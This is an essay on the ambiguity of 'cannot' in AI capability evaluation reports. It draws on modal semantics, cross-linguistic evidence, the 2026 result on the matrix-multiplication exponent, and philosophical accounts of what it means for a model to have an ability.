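# Separating "cannot" from "unlikely to" in AI capability evaluations

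## The different meanings of "cannot"

In a report on an artificial intelligence (AI) system, "the model cannot do this task" can mean at least four things. The first is that the task is logically impossible. For example, no model can work out, for every possible computer program, whether that program will ever stop running, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method for this exists. The second is that the model lacks the ability, as when it loses track halfway through searching a large program for a security flaw, however people prompt it. The third is that the model is not allowed to do the task, as when its developer has forbidden it to recommend doses of prescription drugs. The fourth is that the speaker feels sure the model would fail, because it is small and a few years old, but has never tried it on the task.

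Different things overturn these claims. A better prompt can overturn a finding that a model is unable to do a task, but not Turing's theorem. A new company policy can change what a model is allowed to do without changing what it is able to do.

The wording matters most in a capability evaluation, a set of tests to find out what a model can do. The evaluators may work for the model's developer, a government institute or an independent laboratory. They choose tasks that stand in for an ability somebody cares about, such as breaking into a test network or planning a laboratory procedure. They give the model instructions, tools and a number of attempts, then score the results. They also try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation, because a weak prompt can make a strong model look harmless. The most consequential readers of their report are the developer's managers, who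 decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. They often base this decision on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Regulators, outside researchers, customers and journalists also read the report, and most of them never see the tests and must rely on the wording alone.

### Four kinds of modality

Modality is the part of meaning that concerns possibility and necessity. "Can", "must", "perhaps" and "there is a slight chance that" all express it. Linguists and philosophers sort modal meanings by what the possibility depends on.

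Alethic modality, from the Greek for truth, is possibility or necessity as a matter of fact or logic, regardless of what anyone knows. The standard example is "A circle can't be square", which we can establish without inspecting any circles.

Epistemic modality is possibility or necessity relative to what someone knows or what the evidence shows. The standard example is "He can't be that wealthy". The speaker may have inferred this from the man's car and the street he lives on, but nothing about the man stops him from being rich. English uses the same "can't be" in both sentences, and linguists have not found a language whose grammar distinguishes the two meanings, which is one reason some of them doubt the distinction.

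Circumstantial modality concerns what is possible given certain facts about a thing and its surroundings. Ability is one kind. For example, whether "John can lift 200 pounds" is true depends on John's muscles. Deontic modality concerns what a rule permits or requires, such as a rule that hospital visitors must leave by six.

The line between alethic and circumstantial modality is less sharp than the labels suggest. The encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* reserves "alethic" for possibility in the widest sense and says convincing everyday examples are hard to find. Philosophers often use a scale instead, on which fewer things count as possible as more facts are taken into account. Logic alone does not rule out a person flying by flapping their arms, but the laws of nature do. The facts about one person's injured shoulder rule out still more. A square circle is an example from the wide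 end of the scale, and a model's lack of ability belongs near the narrow end. Claims anywhere on the scale don't depend on what anyone knows, whereas an epistemic claim always depends on somebody's evidence.

*Modality and Language* also notes that "cannot" easily allows an epistemic reading, while "can" hardly does. Someone who sees dark windows might naturally say "Sandy cannot be home", but "Sandy can be home" sounds wrong as a guess about where Sandy is. So a positive finding, "the model can do this", is nearly always about the model, while a negative finding could be about either the model or the evaluator's reasoning. This ambiguity matters in safety evaluations because the negative finding is usually the reassuring one.

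"May not" is more ambiguous than "cannot". In "He may not have any cake", the speaker forbids the cake, while in "He may not be home", the speaker says he might be out. An evaluator who writes "the model may not complete the task" could mean that the model is forbidden to complete it or that it might fail to.

### Kratzer's account

The linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977) argued in *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* that "can" has one neutral meaning, and that context determines which kind of possibility the speaker means. Most later work on the subject builds on this explanation, which is better than supposing that English has several words spelled "can", as it has two spelled "bank". The handbook article *Modality* (2011) sets out the argument with the sentence "John may watch TV", which can be a permission or a guess about John's habits. If each meaning needed its own word, English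 would need two words spelled "may". But the permission could come from his father, his mother, a dormitory or a prison, and each of these would need a separate "may" too. Speakers can also spell out which one they mean, as in "In view of his father's orders, John may watch TV." The added phrase is not redundant, so the "may" that follows it must be neutral between the kinds. This neutral "may" makes the others unnecessary, because when a speaker leaves out the "in view of" phrase, the listener fills it in from the conversation.

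What the neutral word contributes is simple. Start with the facts that the "in view of" phrase picks out; this set of facts is the modal base. Gather every situation in which all of those facts hold. (Linguists speak of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could be.) Call the resulting collection B, and let P be the collection of situations in which the model does the task. Then:

- "The model can do the task" is true if at least one situation in B is also in P (B ∩ P ≠ ∅).
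- "The model must do the task" is true if every situation in B is in P (B ⊆ P).
- "The model cannot do the task" is true if no situation in B is in P (B ∩ P = ∅).

"Cannot" means the same thing every time, and the difference between a logical limit and a company rule lies entirely in B.

Adding a fact to the modal base can therefore only remove situations from B, so the more a speaker holds fixed, the easier it is for "cannot" to be true. If the speaker fixes only a model's weights (the numbers set by training), B still includes situations in which somebody gives the model a better search tool or a month of computing time. If the speaker also fixes the tools, the prompt and a one-hour limit, many of those situations drop out. Two evaluators can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model "can" do the task, because one holds more fixed than the other.

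In Kratzer's example, "Hydrangeas might be growing here" has an epistemic modal base, while "Hydrangeas can grow here" has a circumstantial one, made up of facts about soil and climate. A botanist who knows that no hydrangeas grow in the region will reject the first sentence but may well accept the second. Similarly, a model that nobody has switched on can write poetry, even though it is certainly not writing any.

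Applied to the sentence about the model, the account gives these readings:

| "The model cannot do this task", in view of ... | Kind of modality | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| logic and mathematics | alethic | a method that does the task, and so an error in the supposed proof |
| its weights, tools and computing budget | circumstantial (ability) | a way to get the task done with the same weights, tools and budget |
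| the developer's rules | deontic | a rule that permits it |
| what the evaluators have seen so far | epistemic | evidence in their hands that leaves a success open |

Kratzer later added a second component because the modal base alone gives wrong results in some cases. Suppose a city forbids double parking and fines offenders, and Robin has double-parked. "Robin must pay a fine" is then true. But in a world where everyone obeys the bylaws, nobody double-parks, so Robin pays nothing. Kratzer therefore fixed the facts first, including Robin's offence, and then ranked the remaining worlds by how well they comply with the bylaws. The modal word applies only to the highest-ranked worlds. She called the ranking standard the ordering source.

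In epistemic cases, the ranking runs from normal to far-fetched. Someone who sees wet umbrellas and says "It must be raining" seems to commit to less than someone who says "It is raining". On Kratzer's account, this is because "must" covers only the most normal of the worlds that fit the evidence, and the real world could be one of the odd ones. "Cannot" works the same way because it means "must not be the case that". "He can't be that wealthy" therefore leaves open that he is an eccentric millionaire. An evaluator who uses "cannot" in this way has not ruled out the odd cases, which are a large part of what a safety evaluation is for.

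The account is incomplete, because epistemic modals differ from the other kinds in more than their modal base, as *Modality* goes on to show. When speakers stack two modals, the epistemic one goes on the outside. "John may have to watch TV" means that, for all anyone knows, John is under an obligation. It does not mean that someone permits it to be certain, given what is known, that John watches TV. Likewise, "The model may be able to do this" means that, for all anyone knows, the model has the ability.

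### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is a clear example, with known dates, of a difference between what was possible as far as anyone knew and what was actually possible. Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. For two square grids with n rows each, the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries of the answer.

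Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how researchers lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reached about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" in that value.

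On 2 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that matrix multiplication methods can reach an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, over the complex numbers. Other mathematicians soon re-proved and extended the result, and by the end of the month *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had explained it for specialists. The exponent was then known to lie between 2 and 2.25, so it was still correct to say that it might be 2. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The theorem also shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions for every n, which is half a billion when n is 10,000. OpenAI wrote this second proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit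 bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that two separate checking programs have since accepted an outside rebuild of the proof.

So an exponent of 2 was epistemically possible until the proof on 24 November 2026, because nobody knew it was ruled out. It was alethically impossible all along, so there was no method with that exponent to find in 1969 or in 2025.

The October results also show that whether a "cannot" claim is true depends on what the speaker holds fixed. Maier reports that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that the kind of argument behind the October proof could not give an exponent below 9/4. Whether any possible algorithm could achieve a lower exponent was still open. "We cannot get below 9/4" would therefore have been true if the speaker meant with that kind of argument, but premature if the speaker meant with any algorithm.

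Mathematical truths are the same in every possible world, so there is no possible world where the exponent is 2. Applied strictly, Kratzer's definition would therefore make "the exponent might be 2" false even in 2025, but mathematicians plainly did not mean it in that sense. For mathematical claims, it is safer to let B contain the situations that nobody has yet ruled out, including those that will turn out to be contradictory.

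Aaronson was sceptical of his colleagues' confidence at the time. He had no strong argument that the exponent was above 2, but he had noticed that nobody had a strong argument for 2 either. His criticism was that their confidence exceeded their evidence, and it would have been fair even if the exponent had turned out to be 2.

### Credence

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim their credence, and measure it from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A mathematician in 2025 might have had a credence of 0.95 that the exponent was 2. That mathematician gave high credence to something impossible, and so was wrong about matrices, but may still have reasoned well.

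An evaluator can be uncertain about whether something is possible. For example, they can have a credence of 0.9 that a model cannot do X under conditions C, such as particular tools, a number of attempts and a computing budget. The claim that the model cannot do X under C is circumstantial and concerns the model, while the 0.9 is the evaluator's confidence in that claim. A better-informed colleague could have a credence of 0.5 in the same claim, even though the model has not changed.

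This 0.9 is easily confused with the model's success rate, which is the share of attempts at a task that it completes under stated conditions. Suppose one evaluator has a credence of 0.9 that a model cannot do a task at all, and a credence of 0.1 that it can and succeeds half the time. This evaluator should give the next attempt a 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, chance of success. A second evaluator, working with a different model, is certain that its success rate is 5%. Both make the same forecast for a single attempt, and both could write "the model is unlikely to succeed". Over a hundred independent attempts, the first evaluator should put the chance of at least one success at about 10%, which is the chance that the model can do the task at all. The second should put it at 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is more than 99%. A reader who wants to know what a persistent attacker could do with the model needs to know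 which of these situations "unlikely" describes.

"Unlikely" can also describe a model's propensity, which is how often it does something without being asked. A model that is fully able to write an insulting letter may be very unlikely to write one unprompted.

It is less clear how to interpret a credence when the claim inside it is itself epistemic. Eric Swanson's *Constraint Semantics and the Language of Subjective Uncertainty* describes two hypotheses. On the first, a complete list of the propositions in which Swanson has high credence would leave out his belief that it might rain today. Believing that it might rain is then a state of uncertainty about rain, not confidence in some further fact. On the second, someone who asserts "it might rain" states a proposition about the information available to the speaker or the speaker's community. Evaluators can write clearly without settling this.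 "Credence 0.9 that the model cannot do X under C" makes sense on either view, because the claim inside it is about the model. "Credence 0.9 that the model might be able to do X" is obscure if "might" only expresses uncertainty, and on the second view it is a claim about what somebody's evidence leaves open.

The phrase "cannot be ruled out", common in evaluation reports, means that the model might or might not have the ability. Here "cannot" describes the evaluators, who are unable to exclude the ability based on the tests they have run.

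## The linguistic criticism and what it shows

Some linguists doubt that alethic and epistemic modality are different things. If they are right, there may be little point in asking an evaluator which of the two a "cannot" expresses. They argue that there is no real difference between truth in the world and truth in an individual's mind, so someone who says that a circle can't be square is reporting a judgement, just like someone who says that a neighbour can't be that wealthy. They also argue that nobody has found a language with one grammatical form, such as a verb ending, for the sentence about the circle and a different form for the sentence about the neighbour.

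### Nuyts's position

Jan Nuyts, a linguist at the University of Antwerp, made the point about grammar in *Preliminaries*, the opening chapter of a book on epistemic modality (Nuyts, 2001), and raised the doubt about meaning in a 2006 overview of the field. Horváth (2002), reviewing the 2001 book, quotes its definition of epistemic modality as "an estimation of the likelihood" that some state of affairs is, was or will be true. This definition makes alethic modality look redundant, because likelihood runs along a scale from certainly false to certainly true, and "impossible" is already at the bottom. A speaker who calls a square circle impossible gives it a likelihood of zero, and the remark about the neighbour expresses a slightly higher likelihood.

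In *Modality Revisited*, Nuyts (2025) redefines three kinds of modality (epistemic, deontic and dynamic) and still leaves out alethic modality. Dynamic modality is another name for circumstantial modality, with ability as the central case. He also argues against the usual reasons for treating the three as one family. In *Modality in Mind*, the book that contains this chapter, he classes epistemic statements as attitudes because they express how strongly a speaker is committed to a state of affairs. He groups dynamic statements with time and aspect because they express no such commitment.

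Nuyts rejects the distinction between alethic and epistemic modality but sharply distinguishes epistemic modality from ability. "The model cannot find the flaw" is normally a claim about ability. So even if Nuyts is right to reject the first distinction, an evaluator who writes that sentence is making a different kind of claim from one who writes "we doubt that the model would find the flaw".

Kai von Fintel has a milder doubt in his encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language*. He lists alethic modality, which concerns what is possible in the widest sense, mainly for "historical completeness", since convincing examples in natural language are so hard to find. But he treats epistemic and circumstantial modality as separate kinds, both of primary importance. Outside mathematics and philosophy, a person who says that something is impossible usually has some constraint in mind, such as a train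 timetable or a budget. A claim that an AI model cannot do something is of this kind, with the weights and tools as the constraint, so von Fintel's doubt doesn't apply to it.

### Impossibility and certainty

The case for merging impossibility with certainty starts from the fact that people speaking sincerely call something impossible only when they are certain that it is not so. Immanuel Kant went further. In a passage that von Fintel cites, he wrote that the modality of a judgement "does not contribute to the content of the judgment". A century later, the logician Gottlob Frege held that a speaker who calls a proposition necessary only hints at their grounds for it. According to von Fintel, most descriptive linguists still treat modality as a speaker's comment on a sentence. Carretero (1996) reports that once linguists identified modality with the speaker's point of view, they counted more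 and more expressions as epistemic, including tag questions and the phrase "sort of".

Von Fintel's test is that a mere comment should be hard to put inside a larger sentence, as some phrases are. "If the model, I suspect, failed the test, the company will release it" sounds wrong because "I suspect" comments on a claim, and the "if" clause doesn't make one. But "If the model cannot find the flaw, the company will release it" is good English, and its condition concerns the model, not anyone's certainty. Von Fintel cautiously concludes that some modal expressions are probably comments while others belong to the content, but "cannot" in this sentence is clearly content.

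People can also be certain that something is impossible and be wrong. Some mathematicians felt sure that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2 before OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is 9/4. If "it cannot be higher than 2" had only reported their certainty, the statement would have been true when they said it, but it was false all along.

Sincere speakers do express their beliefs, but they do so with every assertion. A person who says that the kettle is on expresses a belief, yet the sentence is about the kettle. In *Epistemic "Might"*, a philosophy dissertation, Harr (2019) builds on this to argue that even "might", the word that linguists most often treat as purely epistemic, describes circumstances. Someone who says "John is contagious" implies that they believe it, and someone who says "John might be contagious" implies that they are unsure. Harr argues that the second implication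 is no more part of the sentence's meaning than the first. Listeners infer that the speaker is unsure because a speaker who knew whether John was contagious would normally have said so.

Harr's evidence comes from how people explain claims that use "might". "I'm not sure whether John is contagious, because I haven't seen his test results" is a sensible explanation, since missing information explains a lack of certainty. "John might be contagious because I haven't seen his test results" is odd. "John might be contagious because he shared a room with a flu patient" is fine, and it gives a fact about John as the reason. If "might" were about the speaker's information, facts about that information ought to explain why the claim is true, and they don't.

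Harr's analysis would also explain a kind of disagreement that is awkward for the standard view. Suppose one evaluator says that a model might be able to forge a signature, and a colleague who has read more of the test logs replies, "No, it can't." They seem to disagree. But if the first evaluator was only describing what their own evidence left open, the colleague has not contradicted them. Defenders of the standard view can reply, for example, that "might" covers the information of a whole group, but then they have to say which group. On Harr's analysis, the two evaluators disagree about the model and its circumstances.

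Harr argues against the received view, and mathematics is a hard case for the argument because it was reasonable to say in 2025 that the exponent might be 2, although no circumstance left that open. Still, the dissertation makes it difficult to treat the first part of the criticism as settled. Nuyts's definition includes the impossible among the speaker's estimates of likelihood, whereas Harr argues that a word usually taken to express such an estimate describes the world instead.

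Another way to explain away alethic modality is to treat statements of necessity as norms for thought or language, a view Wu (2024) defends in *Alethic modality is deontic*. On this view, "A circle can't be square" would be a rule against applying both words to one figure. Wu argues that findings in linguistics and psychology support the view. It is somewhat plausible for circles but much less so for inability, because no rule about words makes a model lose track halfway through a long program.

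Most philosophers have kept the distinction. Salmón (2024), in *Alethic modalities*, describes a widely held view that gold necessarily has the atomic number 79. People handled gold for thousands of years before anyone had heard of protons, and for all they knew, its atomic number was something else. Salmón attacks a prominent argument for that view, but the dispute is about how far non-epistemic necessity extends, and nobody in it proposes to replace necessity with what people happen to know. Some linguists also study both sides while keeping them apart. Giannakidou and Mari, in *Modal Sentences*, treat truth as an objective dimension and the speaker's judgement of truth as a subjective one.

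The first part of the criticism is therefore weak as a claim about truth, but stronger as advice to linguists, who study what speakers express and may have little use for a category that speakers rarely need.

### What languages mark

The second part of the criticism is an empirical claim, and the nearest large body of evidence is in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a collection of maps that show how grammatical features vary across the world. For chapter 76, the linguists van der Auwera and Ammann checked whether each of 207 languages uses the same forms for epistemic modality and for what they call situational modality. Situational modality concerns what circumstances allow or require, including ability, permission and obligation.

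| Do the same forms express situational and epistemic modality? | Languages | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, for both possibility and necessity | 36 | 17% | English |
| Yes, but only for possibility or only for necessity | 66 | 32% | Hungarian |
| No | 105 | 51% | Evenki |

English is in the first row because "may" and "must" each have two kinds of meaning. West Greenlandic is also in that row. Its suffix *-sinnaa* appears in one sentence meaning "It can fly" and in another meaning that someone may well have left for Nuuk already.

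Evenki, a language of Siberia, instead uses separate endings for situational and epistemic modality. One ending marks situational possibility, as in "The boy who will be able to tell will come soon", and another marks situational necessity, as in "My friend must leave in three hours". Epistemic modality has three other endings, which speakers choose among by the time and type of event. One of them appears in "You probably know that girl". Someone using these endings to report on an AI model would have to choose between describing its ability and estimating what is likely. However, each epistemic ending can mean either "maybe" or "must".

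The English pattern, in which one word covers both meanings, is regional. Van der Auwera and Ammann found that nearly all European languages have high overlap, and that this is true of no other part of the world. Turkish, Hebrew and Egyptian Arabic share the pattern, but most languages further away have no overlap, and they found no language with high overlap in sub-Saharan Africa. English speakers who find the pattern natural are generalising from an unusual region.

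These figures don't refute Nuyts, because situational modality is not the same as alethic modality. The Evenki ending for ability describes what a boy can do given his knowledge and situation. The atlas does not record whether any language has a special form for logical impossibilities such as square circles, so Nuyts could be right about all 207 languages. But evaluators mostly write about ability, which is situational. Some languages do mark the distinction evaluators need, and about half of those in the sample have no form that covers both meanings.

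A language can be among the 105 with no overlap in the atlas without being as clear a case as Evenki, because Van der Auwera and Ammann did not count a shared form as overlap if its main function is something else. Yurok, a language of California, has a particle, *ki*, that can mean "may", "can", "ought", "must" and "will". They treat it as a general marker of tense and mood and therefore don't count it.

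### The same word in different constructions

The count also errs in the other direction, because van der Auwera and Ammann disregarded differences in syntax. In Modern Greek, the verb for "can" changes with its subject when it means ability or permission, as in "The children can leave tomorrow". When it means "perhaps", it stays in a fixed impersonal form, roughly "it can be that the children leave tomorrow". Greek readers can therefore tell the two meanings apart, but van der Auwera and Ammann still count Greek as a language with high overlap.

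Several of the languages that use one word for both senses show a similar split. In Irish, a modal verb takes a verbal noun when it is situational and a full clause when it is epistemic. Hungarian *lehet* takes an infinitive in "Am I allowed to go home?" and a "that" clause in "It may be that I'm coming." Horváth reports that Nuyts found something close to this in Dutch and German. In Nuyts's collections of real speech and writing, most uses of *kunnen* and *können* ("can") were dynamic, and the purely epistemic ones were confined to phrases meaning "it can be that ...".

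The English word "possible" has the same split. Hacquard, in *The grammatical category of modality*, notes that it tends to be about circumstances when followed by an infinitive and about knowledge when followed by a full clause. "It is possible for the model to find the flaw" is about what the model has the means to do, while "It is possible that the model will find the flaw" is a forecast. An evaluator might accept the first sentence and reject the second, for instance if the model has the skill but nobody intends to show it the program.

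Hacquard's explanation starts from tense. The French sentence *Jean a pu prendre le train* has two readings. On the epistemic reading, Jean may have taken the train, given what the speaker knows now. On the other, Jean's circumstances at the time allowed him to take the train, and he took it. The epistemic "can" applies to the whole sentence, including the past tense, while the other "can" is below the tense, next to the verb.

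Hacquard proposes that a modal word gets its range of possibilities from an event, and that the word's position in the sentence determines which event. When the word is outside the tense, the event is the act of speaking, which carries information about what the speaker is committed to. The possibilities are then those that fit this information. When the word is next to the verb, the event is the one the verb describes, here taking the train. That event has circumstances but carries no information, so the possibilities are those that fit the circumstances. A word with one dictionary entry therefore has two meanings, depending on its position.

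The English phrase "could have" has the same two readings. "The model could have copied the answer" may mean that perhaps it did, and nobody has checked. It may also mean that the model had the opportunity to copy the answer, which is true even if the logs show that it never opened the file.

Under Hacquard's account, words for "might" and "must" in the epistemic sense should not be able to sit under a past tense, but in Japanese they can. Hacquard suggests that the Japanese words may be ordinary adjectives, and says that linguists need far more data on languages with separate words for the epistemic sense before they can be sure.

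Ability also seems to demand more than other kinds of possibility. On the standard treatment, which goes back to Kratzer, "can" requires only that at least one situation fit the relevant facts. Kaufmann (2026), in *Perspectives on possibility modals*, notes that this treatment has well-known problems with ability and with means to a goal. Kaufmann proposes a single meaning for "can" that still treats ability differently, because it becomes stronger when the sentence concerns actions under somebody's control and is otherwise equivalent to the standard meaning.

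### Words for impossibility

The English word "cannot" combines a negation with a word for possibility, and many languages build such meanings in the same way. Mucha and colleagues collected new data on Hausa, Thai and Kîîtharaka, three unrelated languages from West Africa, South-East Asia and Kenya. Speakers of all three generally use a negation and a separate modal word to say that something is impossible or unnecessary, but not to say that it is prohibited.

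Uegaki, Mucha and colleagues (2023), in *Deontic priority in the lexicalization of impossibility modals*, proposed a general rule: a language that has a word for any kind of impossibility has one for deontic impossibility, meaning prohibition. A later version by Uegaki, Mucha and Engels (2024), in *Lexicalization, compositionality, and communicative efficiency*, applies to individual words. Any single modal word that can express some kind of impossibility can express prohibition. If this is right, no language has a simple modal word that means only "is unable to", or only "the evidence rules it out". (English "unable" and "impossible" are not counterexamples, because each consists of a negative prefix and a positive word.)

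Their explanation rests on a trade-off. A single word takes less effort than a negation plus a modal, which favours having words for impossibility. But if a word covers many kinds of impossibility, the listener has to guess which one is meant, so its meaning should not be too broad. These two pressures alone would not favour prohibition over the other kinds. The researchers therefore added the assumption that prohibitions are especially useful to communicate, and their computer model then produced the pattern. They have since designed experiments to test it. In one, people rate how useful the different meanings are. In others, pairs of people learn a small artificial language and use it to communicate, so the researchers can see whether the same preference emerges.

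The rule is recent, and the explanation depends on how strong the preference for prohibitions is, but it offers an alternative to Nuyts's reading of the evidence. Parents need to tell children many times a day that something is forbidden, while hardly anyone needs to say that a figure is logically impossible. If languages develop short forms for the meanings people need most, we would expect no special form for alethic impossibility even if every speaker understood the idea.

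### From "not marked" to "not different"

The step from grammar to meaning is the weakest point of the criticism, but it has some support. Languages are numerous and varied, and speakers have had a long time to develop forms for whatever they care about. Some languages have different verb endings for events the speaker witnessed and events the speaker only heard about, and Evenki has separate endings for ability and likelihood. If no language has a form for alethic modality, that is decent evidence that it is not a major part of everyday thought.

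The lack of a separate grammatical form for a distinction is poor evidence that the distinction doesn't exist. English has no verb endings that show whether the speaker saw an event or heard a rumour of it, but English speakers know the difference. *A semantic universal for modality* (Steinert-Threlkeld, Imel and Guo, 2023) discusses a more striking example. In St'át'imcets, a language of British Columbia, the word *k'a* is always epistemic but can be strong or weak. A patient whose medical tests have all come back negative uses it to say "It must be from my worrying." Someone who notices that a car is missing uses it to say "Maybe he's already gone." The reasoning that merges alethic with epistemic modality would also imply that "must" and "maybe" do not differ.

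A defender of Nuyts can reply that other languages mark the difference between "must" and "maybe", whereas none marks the alethic one. This is a fair reply, but it only helps if every real difference is marked in some language's grammar, and there is no reason to believe that. The difference between odd and even numbers is real, for example, but nobody expects a language to use different verb endings for statements about each.

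Shared forms can also have causes unrelated to meaning. Van der Auwera and Ammann report that the overlap between "can" and "may" in West Greenlandic is recent and probably comes from contact with Danish. Greenlanders presumably still distinguish what a bird is able to do from what a traveller has probably done. The meaning of English "can" has also changed. Hacquard traces it from knowing how to do something in Old English to ability, then to what circumstances allow in general and, for some speakers, to what may be the case.

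Nuyts's own approach also counts against the inference. He defines epistemic modality as a category of thought, not of language, and starts from a meaning to see which forms express it. In *Modality in Mind* he argues against assuming that meanings and forms match one to one, and without that assumption a missing form doesn't show that a meaning is missing.

Writers who need a distinction can also make words for it. Medieval Muslim theologians called a thing *mustaḥīl ʿaqlī*, "intellectually impossible", if the mind could not affirm its existence without contradiction. They had similar terms for what is intellectually necessary and for what may or may not exist. They used these terms in proofs of God's existence, and this use differs from modern logic, but the terms describe things rather than a speaker's confidence about them, and they do so without relying on verb endings.

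Whether linguists need a distinction to explain how people speak is a better test of it than whether it has its own form. The distinction between kinds of modality passes this test. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues propose that a word's strength and its kind vary independently. If a word can express epistemic necessity and deontic possibility, it can also express epistemic possibility and deontic necessity. No known language has a word that means only "it must be so" and "you are allowed to", and nobody could state this rule without separating the kinds, even for words that leave the kind open. None of these findings requires a separate alethic category, and Nuyts has the stronger argument on the narrower point that a grammar of English can do without one. Explaining how a proof differs from a hunch still requires that category.

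### What an English reader can recover

The criticism leaves the practical problem of ambiguity. "You can't give these plants too much water" can mean that any amount is harmless, or that too much would kill them. A gardener who misreads it may kill the plants. Tone of voice usually makes the meaning clear in speech, but a written evaluation report has none.

The verb that follows a modal gives English readers one clue to the modal's meaning. Von Fintel observes that "He has to be in his office" can be a deduction or an obligation, while "He has to see his doctor this afternoon" can't be a deduction. Verbs for states, such as "be", allow the epistemic reading, and verbs for actions tend to rule it out. "The model cannot be dangerous" could easily be a deduction, perhaps from the model's small size. "The model cannot write a working exploit" reads more naturally as a statement of ability.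 Tense can reverse this, since "The model cannot have written this exploit" is a deduction about who wrote it.

Paraphrasing separates the senses of "cannot" more reliably. "Is unable to" leaves little doubt that the claim is about the model, "is not allowed to" refers to a rule, and "we are confident that it would fail" is about the evaluators.

When a writer uses "cannot" without qualification, the reason given is often the best guide to what it means. In "The model cannot reach the server because the test machine has no network connection", the reason is something that stops the model. In "The model cannot find the flaw, because it failed in all fifty attempts", the reason is the evidence that persuaded the evaluators, since the failures did not make the model unable to find the flaw. "Because" can introduce either kind of reason, so the reader has to ask whether the reason would still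 hold if nobody had run the test. The machine would still have no network connection, but there would be no failures to cite. How much those failures support depends on what the model was given to work with and what counts as finding the flaw.

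## Stating what it means for a model to be able to do a task

Before testing a model, an evaluator has to decide what counts as being able to do the task. Suppose a model finds a planted security flaw in 3 attempts out of 100. One evaluator might report that it can find the flaw because it sometimes does, while another reports that it cannot because it nearly always fails. Running more attempts won't settle the disagreement, because they agree on the results and differ over what "can" means.

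The evaluator also has to say which system the claim is about and how it was set up, because the claim is hard to check otherwise. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity, such as its name, version and architecture, from the context in which it operates. The context includes the system's settings, tools and limits on queries or computing time.

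### Success when the model "tries"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They treat the model as its weights and architecture alone and count everything else, including the prompt, as background conditions. The evaluator first chooses a range of questions and a standard of success. The model can do the task if, under at least one set of background conditions, the outputs best explained as aiming at the task reliably succeed across those questions.

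The word "reliably" rules out luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every piece of text at random, whatever the user types. It has a tiny chance of printing a correct proof of any theorem, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. Requiring only "at least one set" of conditions means that a poor prompt doesn't count against the model, just as an expert on Ming vases is still an expert in a badly lit room.

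The condition about trying rules out answers that are correct by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to answer 57 to whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The chatbot's answer of 57 is correct, but it followed the instruction without adding the numbers.

"Trying" sounds like a claim about the model's mind, so Harding and Sharadin offer a test of behaviour instead. The model's output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. If a model is adding 23 + 34, it should give a different answer to 24 + 34 but the same answer to "the sum of 23 and 34". The chatbot fails because it still answers 57 when the numbers change.

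Evaluators already use tests of this kind. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that scored well on judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its scores fell on questions where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its correct answers were weak evidence about its causal reasoning.

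Refusals are another reason to ask whether a model is trying. A model with safety training may decline to write a phishing email that it would write very well if it tried. According to Harding and Sharadin, such training mostly changes how often the model tries, not how often it succeeds when it does. They therefore discard every output that is not an attempt and measure success among the rest. The result is weak evidence if few attempts remain or if those attempts cover only a narrow range of questions.

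The behavioural test has a gap, because a model that always answered one more than the true sum would pass it. Its answers would change with the numbers and not with the wording, so the evaluator would record a genuine attempt and a failure, and might conclude that the model can't add. Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators can't always identify the best explanation of an output from behaviour alone, and may have to look inside the model.

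### Luck and control

For other kinds of possibility, if something happens, it was possible. Requiring reliability means rejecting this rule for abilities. In *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* (1976), the philosopher Anthony Kenny also thought that abilities break the rule. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Kenny also claimed that he could not spell "seize", even though he guessed right half the time.

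Kenny's examples also challenge the rule that if it is possible that one of two things happens, then at least one of them is possible. Someone who draws from a shuffled pack can draw a card that is red or black. But Kenny denied both that they can draw a red card and that they can draw a black one, because they have no control over the colour. If Kenny is right, Kratzer's basic definition, on which a single possible success is enough for "can", is too generous for abilities.

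Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, disagrees, but only about single occasions. Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve. A player standing at the line with a racquet and ball also has the specific ability to serve now. Mandelkern agrees that one lucky bullseye doesn't show a general ability to hit bullseyes. The dispute is about whether the thrower was able to hit the bullseye on that throw.

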